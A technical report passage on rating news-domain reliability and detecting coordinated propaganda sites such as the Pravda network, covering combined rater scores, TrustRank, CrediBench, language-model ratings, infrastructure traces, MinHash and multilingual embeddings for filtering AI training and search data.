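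Raters use different scales and cover different sites, which makes their lists awkward to combine. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, merged six sets of ratings into one score for 11,520 domains:

- NewsGuard's ratings of 8,178 domains
- a collection of older lists that Lasser and other researchers had already combined, covering 4,767 domains
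- MBFC's ratings of 3,216 domains
- the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites taken from MBFC's lowest ratings
- 283 ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company that has at least three analysts, with left, right and centre views, judge each article
- 60 domains that eight professional fact-checkers had rated for trustworthiness

The researchers first rescaled every rating to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The Iffy index contains only bad sites, so they gave those a 0 and every other domain a 1. Some raters grade several qualities, such as accuracy and political bias. The researchers kept these as separate columns and added their averages and minimums, for a total of 16 columns.

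Most domains were missing ratings in most columns. A machine-learning program predicted each missing rating from the domain's existing ratings. The researchers tested this step by hiding known values, which the program recovered relatively well.

They then used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many related columns in a few. For a domain with ratings x₁, x₂ and so on, it calculates a weighted sum:

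score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The same weights apply to every domain. They are chosen to make the scores differ as much as possible across domains, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Without that limit, scaling up the weights would always increase the differences. The resulting weighted sum is the first principal component, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The first component, a site's general reputation among the raters, accounts for 68.21 percent of the variation in the filled-in ratings. That figure probably overstates how much independent raters agree, because some columns are averages of others and the Iffy index comes from MBFC.

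The original ratings, before any gaps were filled in, measure agreement more directly. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. So raters broadly agree about which sites are better, but they can differ a lot on a particular site. For example, Common Dreams, a left-wing American site, got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

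Raters also differ in how harshly they score domains. The fact-checkers put 80 percent of their domains below 0.60, while Ad Fontes put 29 percent of its domains there. The gap is partly because the fact-checkers' list included many sites known for fake news. Even so, a developer can't apply NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 to another rater's scores.

NewsGuard doesn't let researchers publish combined scores that include its ratings, so the public scores leave them out. Including them made little difference to the overall results. But for a domain that only NewsGuard had rated, the public score is almost entirely a prediction of how the other raters would have rated it.

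Merging lists also takes some human judgement. Science Feedback explains that for its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, another combined set, an analyst read the newspaper descriptions published in the French weekly *Courrier International* and turned them into numbers.

### From a score to a decision

To use such a score, a developer has to pick a cut-off. The example below applies two cut-offs to some of the scores that Lin and colleagues published.

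| Website | Combined score | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1.00 | Keep | Keep |
| New York Times | 0.86 | Keep | Keep |
| Huffington Post | 0.72 | Keep | Keep |
| Common Dreams | 0.54 | Keep | Drop |
| Fox News | 0.53 | Keep | Drop |
| Raw Story | 0.46 | Drop | Drop |
| Breitbart | 0.30 | Drop | Drop |
| A site nobody has rated | None | ? | ? |

The Pravda sites aimed at foreign readers belong in the last row. The ratings date from 2022, before the first of those sites existed.

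*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for evidence about a news article and writes a report on whether to trust it. One of its filters selected the three best documents from domains scoring at least 0.7, and the researchers gave every unrated domain a score of 0. That would exclude a new Pravda site, along with every unrated small newspaper.

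Requiring a combined score would exclude almost the entire web. Kondrup and colleagues counted 50.7 million domains in Common Crawl data for November 2024, so at most one domain in 4,400 has such a score. This may be tolerable for a search system that needs only three good documents, but hardly for a training corpus.

Keeping all unrated domains lets every new propaganda site through. The Iffy column has the same weakness. It gives whatdoesitmean.com a perfect 1 because the site isn't in the index, even though the fact-checkers scored it at 0. A developer can also have a model predict the missing scores. The treatment of unrated domains matters far more for catching new networks than the choice between a cutoff of 0.5 and one of 0.7.

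### Where ratings fall short

NewsGuard says its ratings cover more than 35,000 sources, including social media accounts and podcasts, and the publishers behind over 95 percent of online engagement with news. This focus on engagement is sensible for human readers but less reassuring for a language model, because a crawler can collect thousands of articles from a site that almost nobody visits, as with many Pravda sites.

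Coverage is also thinner outside English and a few other western European languages, while the Pravda network publishes in dozens. Tilde's developers had to go through the 300 most common domains in each language and supplement public lists with their own.

New sites are a problem in any language. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) point out in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* that a new domain has no reputation to rate. The American sites that NPR investigated appeared in ChatGPT's citations within about six weeks of their launch, so a three-month cycle like NewsGuard's in 2019 would be too slow. NewsGuard says it now has a rapid response team to find new sites and changed addresses, but this only helps developers who receive the updates. A fixed set of scores doesn't cover sites launched after it was compiled, and the set from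 Lin and colleagues reflects the web of 2022.

Renaming a site causes similar trouble. RT and Sputnik put identical copies of their sites on unblocked domains, according to *Catch Me If EU Can* from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. New subdomains are easier to handle if the filter matches everything under a listed domain, not just the exact addresses on the list.

A site gets one score even if its articles vary in quality. Low-rated sites often reprint accurate reports from news agencies such as the Associated Press, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and a filter removes these too. Well-rated sites also sometimes repeat false claims. A single score would mean very little for platforms such as YouTube and WordPress, where anyone can publish. NewsGuard describes such platforms but doesn't score them, so a filter needs a separate rule for them.

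### Are the raters politically biased?

Conservative critics accuse NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers and marking down right-wing outlets, according to InfluenceWatch, a project of a conservative research group. NewsGuard denies this and argues that its criteria are apolitical because there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections.

That is a good answer for corrections, but 40 of NewsGuard's 100 points depend on whether a site publishes falsehoods or presents information unfairly. These are harder to judge, and NewsGuard repeatedly describes them in its rules as "in NewsGuard's judgment".

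Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's ratings, according to the institute's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*. They say small, very partisan sites score low because they lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard's criteria reward. The study also cites the agreement between raters that Lin and colleagues found. That agreement makes a bias unique to NewsGuard less likely but, as Lin and colleagues note, can't rule out a bias that all the raters share. Jana Lasser co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent.

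The published examples don't show whether gaps between sites reflect real differences in accuracy or the raters' politics, either. Some left-wing sites have low combined scores, such as Daily Kos at 0.41, below the right-wing Daily Caller at 0.47. But the right-wing sites Breitbart and Newsmax, at about 0.3, score well below the left-wing Raw Story and Common Dreams. To find the cause, somebody would have to check the accuracy of a random sample of articles from each site without knowing where they came from.

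The dispute has also reached the US government, where the Federal Trade Commission began investigating NewsGuard in 2025. Later that year, it allowed the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic to merge on conditions that limit their use of such ratings when placing advertisements. NewsGuard sued the commission in February 2026, arguing that it had violated the company's right to free speech. The merger conditions don't apply to AI developers.

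How much this dispute affects an AI developer depends on the cut-off. At 0.7, the filter in the example drops Fox News and keeps the Huffington Post, which many Americans would see as a political choice. At 0.2, it keeps both, as well as Breitbart, but still drops Infowars (0.05) and Natural News (0.00).

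## Predicting the reputation of unrated domains

Human raters have scored only a tiny fraction of the web's domains, so a developer who wants scores for the rest has to predict them. The prediction can draw on which sites link to a domain, the content published there, or information about it that a language model retained from training.

### Trust that spreads through links

The oldest approach uses a web graph, a map of sites and the hyperlinks between them. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed having people check a small set of "seed" sites by hand and a program then spread trust from the good ones along their links. This relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Bad sites often link to good ones, so a site gets trust only from the links it receives.

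TrustRank is a variant of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking pages, in which a page scores highly if high-scoring pages link to it. The program repeats one update until the scores settle:

t = αMt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of trust scores, one for each site. M is a table of the links, with a row and a column for every site. If a site links to n others, its column has 1/n in each of their rows and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying M by t divides each site's trust equally among the sites it links to. The list d holds the starting trust, a total of 1 split equally among the good seeds, with 0 for all other sites. The number α, usually 0.85, is the share of trust that travels along links in each round. The rest goes back to the seeds, so trust fades with distance from them.

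The example below puts four invented sites on a small graph from the TrustRank paper. A new local paper links to a national broadcaster, which is the only seed. The broadcaster links to a regional paper. The regional paper links back to the broadcaster and also to a propaganda site, whose story it is rebutting. Written out for each site, the update is:

- local paper = 0, because nobody links to it
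- broadcaster = 0.85 × (local paper + ½ × regional paper) + 0.15
- regional paper = 0.85 × broadcaster
- propaganda site = 0.85 × ½ × regional paper

| Site | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled | Settled, with one bought link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcaster | 1 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Regional paper | 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Propaganda site | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

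The settled scores contain two mistakes. The honest local paper has no trust, and the propaganda site has some because the formula treats a link from a rebuttal like any other link. The second mistake matters in practice because many ordinary websites link to Pravda sites.

In the last column, the propaganda site also buys a link from the broadcaster. The broadcaster now divides its trust between two sites, and the propaganda site overtakes the regional paper.

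A site can sometimes get such links without paying for them. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers posting links on unmoderated message boards, so that a good site appears to endorse a bad one. Spammers also build "honey pots", which are pages that offer something useful, such as copies of software manuals, but also contain hidden links to spam. When other people link to the manuals, the page gains trust and passes it to the spam through the hidden links.

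*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) examines "link schemes", sites that link heavily to unreliable domains. Some of them promote scam casinos alongside unreliable news, which suggests that their operators sell links in bulk, though the evidence for payment is anecdotal. Removing link schemes from the web graph lowered the predicted ranking and traffic of unreliable news sites.

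### How well TrustRank worked

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003. They examined 1,250 candidate seeds by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a government, university or company. They then judged a separate sample, in which 135 of the 748 usable sites were spam.

The sites with the highest TrustRank scores included almost no spam, whereas ordinary PageRank placed a good deal of it near the top. TrustRank did much less well further down. At one middling cut-off, 86 percent of the sites it kept were good, compared with 82 percent of the whole sample, and it kept only 55 percent of the good sites. TrustRank is therefore better at finding a small group of safe sites than at sorting the rest.

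About 13 million of the sites, or 43 percent, had no incoming links and scored zero. The researchers were not very concerned, because a search engine would rank those sites low anyway. The gap matters more to a developer choosing training text, since a crawler may collect those sites' pages regardless of rank.

The method can also run backwards. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (2012) describes AntiTrustRank, which starts from known spam and spreads distrust to the pages that link to it. This could help find sites that support a propaganda network, but it would also lower the scores of fact-checkers that link to the network's articles. With both methods, whoever runs them has to choose the cut-off score.

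A more basic limitation is that TrustRank was built to find spam. A state news agency that thousands of reputable newspapers link to would probably score very well, no matter how often it published falsehoods.

### CrediBench

Modern systems learn from human ratings which patterns of links and text go with a reliable site. The largest public attempt for whole domains is CrediBench, from Kondrup and colleagues. It works like this:

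1. Each month's Common Crawl release supplies the links. The program turns them into a web graph in which each point is a domain. The graphs for October to December 2024 have between 45 and 50.7 million domains and between 1 and 1.2 billion links.
2. The program drops domains with fewer than three links, to make the graph more manageable.
3. It collects the text that Common Crawl saved from the remaining domains, between 116 and 167 gigabytes a month. A language model converts each domain's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
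4. A graph neural network produces a second list of numbers for each domain, based on its links. It gathers information from the domain's neighbours, then from their neighbours, and so on, and learns how much weight each should have. Going out three steps worked best.
5. The program averages these lists over several months and joins the two together. A small neural network then learns to predict the human rating from the result.

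The researchers trained one version to predict the combined scores from Lin and colleagues, which run from 0 to 1. They used 60 percent of the rated sites for training, 20 percent for adjusting the model and 20 percent for the final test. They trained another version to classify domains as credible or not credible. The table gives results for December 2024.

| Method | Mean error in score | Accuracy in sorting |
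|---|---|---|
| The same answer for every site | 0.167 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini, given only the name | 0.162 | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 | 54% |
| An earlier model using link counts | 0.145 | 56% |
| CrediBench, links only | 0.128 | 69% |
| CrediBench, text only | 0.118 | 63% |
| CrediBench, links and text | 0.111 | 84% |
| CrediBench, links and text over three months | 0.107 | 85% |

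Kondrup and colleagues report this as a fall in mean error from 0.162 to 0.107 and a rise in accuracy from 56 to 85 percent. The error comparison is rather generous, because the 0.162 comes from a language model that saw only names and barely did better than guessing the same value for every site. Compared with the earlier link-based model, the error falls from 0.145 to 0.107, about a quarter, which is still a solid improvement.

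Most of the gain in predicting scores comes from the text. Adding a billion links reduces the error only from 0.118 to 0.111, and adding earlier months lowers it to 0.107. Links help far more in the sorting task.

With a mean error of 0.107, the predictions can separate Reuters from Infowars but are too imprecise for sites near a cut-off. Fox News, at 0.53, and Raw Story, at 0.46, are both within 0.107 of a cut-off of 0.5, so a typical error could put either on the wrong side. The largest error was about 0.5, half the scale.

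Models that use only links also go out of date quickly and would need retraining every month. Only 19 percent of the links that appeared in the three months were there throughout. A links-only model trained on November's graph was 74 percent accurate in November and 54 percent in December, little better than giving every site the same answer. A model that also used text fell only from 81.5 to 79 percent.

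### What the 85 percent measures

The accuracy figure is very weak evidence of how well the sorting model detects propaganda, because the great majority of the 662,575 labelled domains it learned from come from collections built to study phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up passwords or bank details. These collections also contain legitimate sites for comparison.

| Source of labels | Domains |
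|---|---|
| Phishing collections | 649,825 |
| Malware list | 31,540 |
| Misinformation lists | 4,818 |
| Wikipedia's source lists | 3,935 |

(Some domains appear in more than one collection, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

Only 4,818 labels come from misinformation lists, of which 2,221 mark unreliable domains and the rest mark reliable ones. If the test set had the same mix as the labels, a model that misclassified every site on those lists would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The test set's actual mix is uncertain because phishing sites tend to disappear quickly, and many won't be in a given month's crawl.

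Kondrup and colleagues also trained models on one type of label at a time and tested them on all types. The model trained on phishing collections was 76 percent accurate, almost as accurate as one trained on every type. The model trained on misinformation lists was only 47 percent accurate. Its training set was far smaller, which may explain part of the gap, but the result also suggests that the signs of an unreliable news site don't help identify phishing sites. This is probably because a phishing site usually imitates a bank or a shop and may last only a few days, while the operators of a propaganda site want it to attract readers and links and stay online for a long time.

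For a developer worried about coordinated news sites, the error of 0.107 is the better guide because it comes from news sites that people have rated. But rated sites tend to be established, so the error on new sites could be larger.

A smaller study of news sites alone had more modest results. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) built a graph of sites from 24,658 English-language Telegram chats. They connected two sites if the same chats shared both more often than chance would predict. Their model then predicted whether each site fell in the bottom, middle or top third of the same 0-to-1 scale.

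The model was 55 percent accurate with article text alone and 63 percent accurate with the graph added. With the graph, it identified 101 of the 171 unreliable sites in the test, a recall of 59 percent. Averaging the scores of a site's neighbours gave 38 percent, against 36 percent for random guessing, so those scores are a weak clue by themselves. Keßler and colleagues were testing whether the graph helps and made little effort to maximise accuracy, so a better model could probably achieve higher accuracy with the same data.

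*Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) finds that a source's interactions with other sources are enough to predict its reliability to some degree, and that adding content improves the prediction.

### Judging a site by its articles

A professional rater reads a site's articles before grading it. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that imitates this and never sees the site's name. Llama 3.3, a Meta language model, reads each article and answers four questions:

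- Is it factual, mixed or misleading, compared with what a Google search turns up?
- Does it use propaganda techniques?
- Is it politically biased?
- Does the headline misrepresent the text?

The system gives recent articles more weight, according to this formula:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the newest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from two years before counts a third. The system adds up the weights in each category and converts them to shares, such as the share of factual articles. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests on those shares, then rates the site's credibility as low, medium or high.

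The researchers tested it on 300 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, 100 at each level, with 25,141 English articles. Accuracy was 88.4 percent with the full set of weighted signals and 83.4 percent without weighting. The share of factual articles mattered most, followed by the share free of propaganda. Page design and popularity contributed almost nothing.

Recent articles seem to be a better guide to a site's current rating, though the gain is about 15 sites out of 300. Some of the corrections also look fragile. In a related test of factual reporting, the sample for cbssports.com had 16 factual articles, one mixed and one misleading. The mixed and misleading articles dated from 2016, so giving recent articles more weight raised the factual share from about 89 to 90 percent, which was enough to move the site up a level to match the human rating.

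Most of the errors came from sites with few articles. The system rated Fox News as highly credible because the only Fox article in the dataset was accurate and neutral. Another site, act.tv, had four articles from 2016 and one from 2025. Llama misjudged the newest one, which counted ten times as much as each of the others, so the site's rating was wrong. No site with eight or more articles was misclassified, and the researchers recommend using more than eight.

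They also held back 60 sites with articles published after Llama 3.3's release, so the model could not have seen those articles in training. Thirty of the sites were also new. The system classified 55 of the 60 correctly, or 92 percent, and missed the other five by one level. GPT-5.5, a larger OpenAI model, was right 55.7 percent of the time when it relied on its prior knowledge of the sites. Random guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time.

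That is the most encouraging result so far for new sites. Even if all five errors fell among the 30 new sites, the system still got 25 of them right. But the time weighting can't explain this result. Nearly all articles on a site less than a year old have the same weight, so the benefit has to come from reading them.

A coordinated network would also be a harder test. The factual check depends on Google, and for a story in a data void the search may return other copies of the same story. A patient operator could publish mostly harmless material. The older portals that VIGINUM found had run sport and municipal news for years, and averaging over their articles might produce a good score.

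### Asking a language model about a domain

Giving a language model a domain name and asking how reliable the site is would take far fewer resources. This works tolerably for famous sites. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who asked nine language models to rate sites by name. The models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of human experts, but 0.79 with one another. Taking a vote among several models would therefore correct fewer mistakes than one might hope, because they tend to make the same ones. The models also tended to rate left-leaning sites more favourably.

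With an unfamiliar site, a model can decline to answer or guess. In the CrediBench tests, GPT-5-mini declined to rate between 20 and 40 percent of domains by name, and about 5 percent when it could search the web. Declining is the better outcome, as some examples from Eldifrawi and colleagues show:

| Domain | Human rating | Model's rating | Model's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gooddaytemple.com | Low | Llama 3.3: low | It had no information about the site |
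| gooddaytemple.com | Low | Gemma 3: medium | It described a Californian charity with a four-star rating |
| migrationcenter.co.uk | Low | Llama 3.3: medium | The name suggested a visa service |
| witneygazette.com | High | Llama 3.3: medium | The name suggested a local newspaper |
| quantisophy.com | Low | Gemma 3: high | It described an owner with a physics doctorate and a banking career |

The researchers judged that Gemma, a Google model, had made up both the charity and the banker's credentials. Llama's one correct answer was no more informative, because Llama would presumably have given the same answer for an honest site it had never heard of. A propagandist who knew that a developer used such ratings could choose a sensible name. Many already do, including whoever set up the ten fake local news outlets that NPR found.

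*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested a related skill on a much larger scale. It asked five small open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to judge the "authority" of 10,000 domains from a Chinese collection of web searches. The correct answers were the domains' PageRank scores on Google's scale, from 0 to 9.

The best model, Qwen3-32B, ranked domains in an order that had a correlation of 0.75 with the PageRank order when it saw only their names and scored two at a time. Adding text from the pages lowered the correlation to 0.70. The drop was larger when the model scored ten domains at a time, from 0.74 to 0.63. Yao and colleagues suggest that long passages distract the model with style and fluency.

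Qwen3-32B picked the higher-scoring domain by name 99 percent of the time when the two PageRank scores differed by at least five points. When they differed by two points or less, its accuracy fell to 37 percent, which is below chance. Page text raised accuracy on these close pairs to 73 percent.

The models generally overrated obscure sites. Qwen3-32B gave a 6 to an address for the Chinese discussion forum Baidu Tieba, which had a PageRank of 0 in the data, probably because the model recognised the brand. Sometimes the model's score was arguably better than the PageRank. It gave a 9 to the website of Xinjiang's education department, which is an authority on its own rules and announcements but had a PageRank of only 2 because few sites link to it.

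But authority in this sense means prominence and official standing, and a government website can have both while publishing propaganda. A filter built on these scores would probably favour a state news agency over a small independent outlet that contradicts it.

Authority scores helped with everyday misinformation. Yao and colleagues wrote 120 yes-or-no questions, such as whether vitamin D prevents heart disease and cancer, and collected ten web pages for each, mixing prominent and obscure sources. The models scored each source's authority from its web address. Answering from only the top-scoring page, instead of all ten, raised accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-14B improved most, from 58 to 77 percent. Using only the page most relevant to the question made four of the five models less accurate.

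The test is small, and random guessing would answer about half of its yes-or-no questions correctly. It also favors the method, because prominent sources tend to be correct about medical myths. It did not include sites whose owners had bought links or chosen domain names to fool the filter.

### New domains

A new site has few links and little history, whether it is run by a propagandist or a local newspaper. TrustRank would give both a score of zero. CrediBench would leave both out of its graph until they had three links, and its best results come from averaging three months of data.

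Waiting for more evidence may even favour propagandists. The system that reads articles needs more than eight of them to be reliable. Software that copies news can publish that many in minutes, while a small newsroom may take a week. Links are also easier to get for someone who will pay for them or already owns dozens of other sites.

It seems more sensible for a developer to record new sites as unknown than to give them a low score. A search system can then look for confirmation elsewhere, and a training pipeline can leave the pages for a later crawl. Treating a site's newness as a warning sign would penalise every honest new site along with the fakes.

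## Detecting sites that publish in coordination

A new website has no reputation, but its operator may also run a site that has one. If investigators can show this, a developer can treat the new site like the old one from its first day. The evidence can come from the sites' technical set-up, text, publishing times and links. Nearly all such evidence can also have an innocent explanation, so investigators spend much of their effort ruling out coincidence.

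### Shared infrastructure

Setting up a website leaves records. The public lookup service WHOIS shows when somebody registered a domain, through which company and sometimes under what name. The site's server has an IP address. If the site encrypts its traffic, it also has a certificate that lists every domain the certificate covers. Many owners install a visitor-counting or advertising service, such as Google Analytics, which puts their account number in the page's code. Two sites with the same number normally report to the same account, unless somebody copied the code without removing the number.

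VIGINUM used traces like these to get from one Pravda site to a network of 193:

1. The five sites aimed at the West had one server address, the same page structure and the same outgoing links. Four of the five domains dated from June 24, 2023.
2. Their design resembled that of some news sites for Ukrainian towns that the analysts already knew. Both groups also had the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. Software can turn an icon into a short number, and anyone can then search for other sites whose icon gives that number.
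3. The code of the Ukrainian sites contained the string "ZOV", three letters that Russian forces paint on their vehicles. The analysts found 41 sites with it.
4. Those 41 sites ran on three addresses that all began with 178.21.15. The analysts requested pravda-fr.com from all 255 possible addresses in that range and found it at one of them.
5. The addresses led to the 147 older portals. At least nine of the portals' server addresses gave out the same E-Tag, a label that a server attaches to a file so that browsers can tell whether it has changed.

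The odd string in the code is far better evidence than the shared host. The addresses of the Pravda sites and the Ukrainian town sites belong to Reg.ru, a large Russian hosting company with many unrelated customers, so the shared host shows very little on its own.

A simple way to account for this is to weight each shared trace by its rarity:

weight = ln(number of sites examined / number of sites with the trace)

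Suppose an investigator examines a million sites. If 100,000 of them use the same host, sharing that host gets a weight of ln(10), or 2.3. If only 50 have the same icon, sharing that icon gets a weight of ln(20,000), or 9.9. Simply adding the weights can overstate the evidence, because traces often occur together. Sites built from one template usually have the same icon and the same code, so those two matches should count as one piece of evidence.

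VIGINUM's second report links the network to a company, TigerWeb, through archived copies of the network's pages. Footers archived from 2016 onwards credited TigerWeb with "development and technical support", and footers from 2014 gave an email address belonging to its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko. By the time of the report, TigerWeb's logo had been removed and a generic address had replaced Shevchenko's, so an investigator who checked only the live pages would have missed both links.

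Such a trace can also mislead. TigerWeb built websites for caterers, sports organisations, medical firms and transport companies, and its logo appears in their footers too. A program that linked every site with a TigerWeb footer would wrongly label unrelated businesses, such as a Crimean restaurant, as part of a propaganda network.

Registration times gave further evidence. Someone registered 25 of the network's sites less than three minutes apart on December 2, 2013, and 30 more within a few minutes on November 29, 2018. The 37 American sites that NPR investigated in 2026 have the same pattern. Thousands of unrelated people register domains in any given minute, so a burst shows that one person or program registered the names only if the investigator has other reasons to group them.

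### Can a program do this automatically?

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a model on 33 features of a site's domain, certificate and hosting to detect disinformation sites before they published their first article. Their data covered 551 disinformation sites, 553 news sites and 555 other sites.

On this collection, the model ranked a randomly chosen disinformation site as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other site about 95 percent of the time. Facts about the domain mattered most, such as whether its name contained a word like "herald" or "tribune".

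The researchers then ran it for five days on 1.3 million websites that had just appeared in registration records, certificate logs or social media posts. They checked 100 of the sites it had labelled as disinformation and found a precision of 5 percent. That is high enough if a person reviews the alerts, and the trial did find two disinformation sites that nobody had reported, but it is far too low for an automatic exclusion list.

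Most of the drop probably comes from the mix of sites. A third of the training examples were disinformation, but almost no sites on the open web are, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Hounsel and colleagues also suspect that the model may partly have learned to recognise dead websites, because only about 34 percent of the disinformation sites in their data were still online, compared with all of the news sites.

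The study also found that some obvious traces are less useful than they look. Adding Google Analytics numbers didn't improve the model, though they might still help with the separate task of linking two sites. Certificates contributed little. News companies often put their subsidiaries on one certificate, and cheap hosting companies do the same with unrelated customers.

An operator can avoid many of these checks, though some of the changes have drawbacks. Changing a page theme is free, but to use an old domain the operator has to buy one or plan years ahead. Dropping "news" from a site's name would remove one of the model's best clues, but it would also make the site less convincing to readers.

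### Finding copied text

Copying is harder to hide, because these networks rely on it to produce so many articles. Finding copies is difficult because there are so many pairs of articles to compare. The 15 million Pravda articles that CheckFirst collected form about 113 trillion pairs, and a web crawl is far larger. Engineers therefore use a faster method called MinHash, which developers also use to remove duplicates from training text.

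The program first cuts each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. Take these two sentences:

- The ministry denied the report on Monday
- The ministry denied the report on Tuesday

With three-word shingles, each has five, from "the ministry denied" to "report on Monday" or "report on Tuesday". Four appear in both sentences, and there are six different shingles in all. The Jaccard similarity is the number in common divided by the total number of different ones:

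J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 4/6 = 0.67

Comparing full sets of shingles for every pair would take too long, so the program makes a short signature for each document. A hash function gives every shingle a fixed number that looks random, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each document. Each of the six shingles in the example is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The two sentences' lowest numbers match only when that shingle is one of the four they share, so the chance of a match is 4/6, the same as their Jaccard similarity.

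One match is weak evidence of similarity, so the program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions and gets 100 numbers per document. The share of numbers that match between two documents is an estimate of their similarity. If their true similarity is 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04.

That still leaves 113 trillion pairs of signatures. To avoid comparing them all, the program splits each signature into b bands of r numbers and sorts documents by band. It compares two documents only if all r numbers match in at least one band. For documents of similarity s:

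- the chance that one band matches completely is s^r
- the chance that it doesn't is 1 − s^r
- the chance that none of the b bands matches is (1 − s^r)^b
- the chance that the program compares the pair is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of five numbers (r = 5, b = 20), this gives:

| Similarity s | Chance that one band matches | Chance of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
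| 0.5 | 3.1% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 32.8% | 99.96% |

The program almost never misses a close copy with a similarity of 0.8, and it skips more than 95 percent of pairs at 0.3. It can then calculate the exact similarity of the remaining pairs. Using more numbers per band makes the program skip more pairs, while using more bands makes it skip fewer.

### Translation and paraphrase

Shingle matching only detects copies that keep the original wording. Changing every third word leaves no three-word shingle intact, even though a reader would immediately see that the texts match. A translation shares almost no words with the original except names and numbers, so its similarity is close to zero and the program never compares the two. This is a serious gap in detecting the Pravda network, which DFRLab describes as relying heavily on machine translation.

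Clumsy translation sometimes also leaves traces. In a TASS story on the French Pravda site, the surname of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, became "the Column". If the same mistake appears on several sites, they probably used the same translation. This clue will become rarer as translation software improves.

Comparing the meaning of texts is a more lasting solution. A good multilingual embedding assigns similar lists of numbers to texts that mean the same thing in different languages.

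VIGINUM's own researchers built a method on this. Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking information manipulation*, sort pairs of short messages as follows:

1. Count the letters that would have to change to turn one message into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. If the result is below 0.31, call the pair copy-paste.
2. Otherwise, compare the embeddings. If the meanings are too far apart, there is no match.
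3. If the meanings are close and the languages are the same, call it rewording. If the languages differ, call it translation.

The test set had 12,000 pairs, most of them made with ChatGPT and the translation program DeepL. The embedding separated pairs with the same meaning from unrelated pairs with 99 percent precision and recall. It was less accurate at telling copy-paste from rewording, with about 93 percent precision and recall.

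These figures probably overstate performance on news, because the unrelated pairs were random messages from the same collection, which are easy to tell apart. Two reporters who independently cover the same explosion write texts with nearly the same meaning, and an embedding will place them close together. Similar meaning may therefore show only that two sites covered the same event, while identical wording is strong evidence of copying.

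Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, trained an embedding model that represents each full news article as a list of 768 numbers. The first 192 capture the broad theme, the first 384 the topic, and the full list the specific event. To train the model to ignore style and language, they had GPT-4o rewrite each article three times as if for different websites, and translate a random selection for a total of 54 languages.

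The model scored a pair of articles about the same event higher than a pair about different events 96 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent before this training. Most of the test articles were GPT-4o translations, which may be easier to match than articles that journalists wrote in those languages.

The model is weaker in some languages. Portuguese scored 0.84 and Burmese 0.45 on a measure of how well the arrangement of articles in a language matches the arrangement in English. The researchers say Kannada and Malayalam also need more training text.

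Machine paraphrase makes these tools more necessary, though its measured use was still small a few years ago. In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) looked for machine-written text among social media posts that fact-checkers had examined. Its share rose from 0.93 percent in 2021 to 1.85 percent in 2023. The true share was probably higher because they counted only the clearest cases. Their data end in early 2024.

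### Timing and links

Sites run by the same operator often act at the same time. The Facebook pages of the older portals aimed at Russia all stopped posting on March 17, 2020, and the last post on each was the same item, shared from the page of crimea-news.com. In the summer of 2023, the French and English Pravda channels on Telegram both published around the clock. The French channel never posted more than nine articles in an hour, and the English one did so only twice. The nine-article limit is presumably a setting in their shared software.

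Publishing at about the same time is much weaker evidence of coordination, because every outlet reacts to the same news. A test has to show that two publishers post closer together in time than chance would predict. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) develops such a test for social media accounts, and the same reasoning applies to websites.

For each item that two accounts both shared, the test measures the average gap between them. It then shuffles the times at random 100 times and counts how often the gap is as short as the real one. If this happens twice, the p-value, the probability of such a short gap by chance, is (2 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.03. The test combines the p-values for all the items a pair shared and converts them into a score:

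score = −ln(p) − 1

Unrelated pairs average zero. A p-value of 0.03 gives a score of about 2.5.

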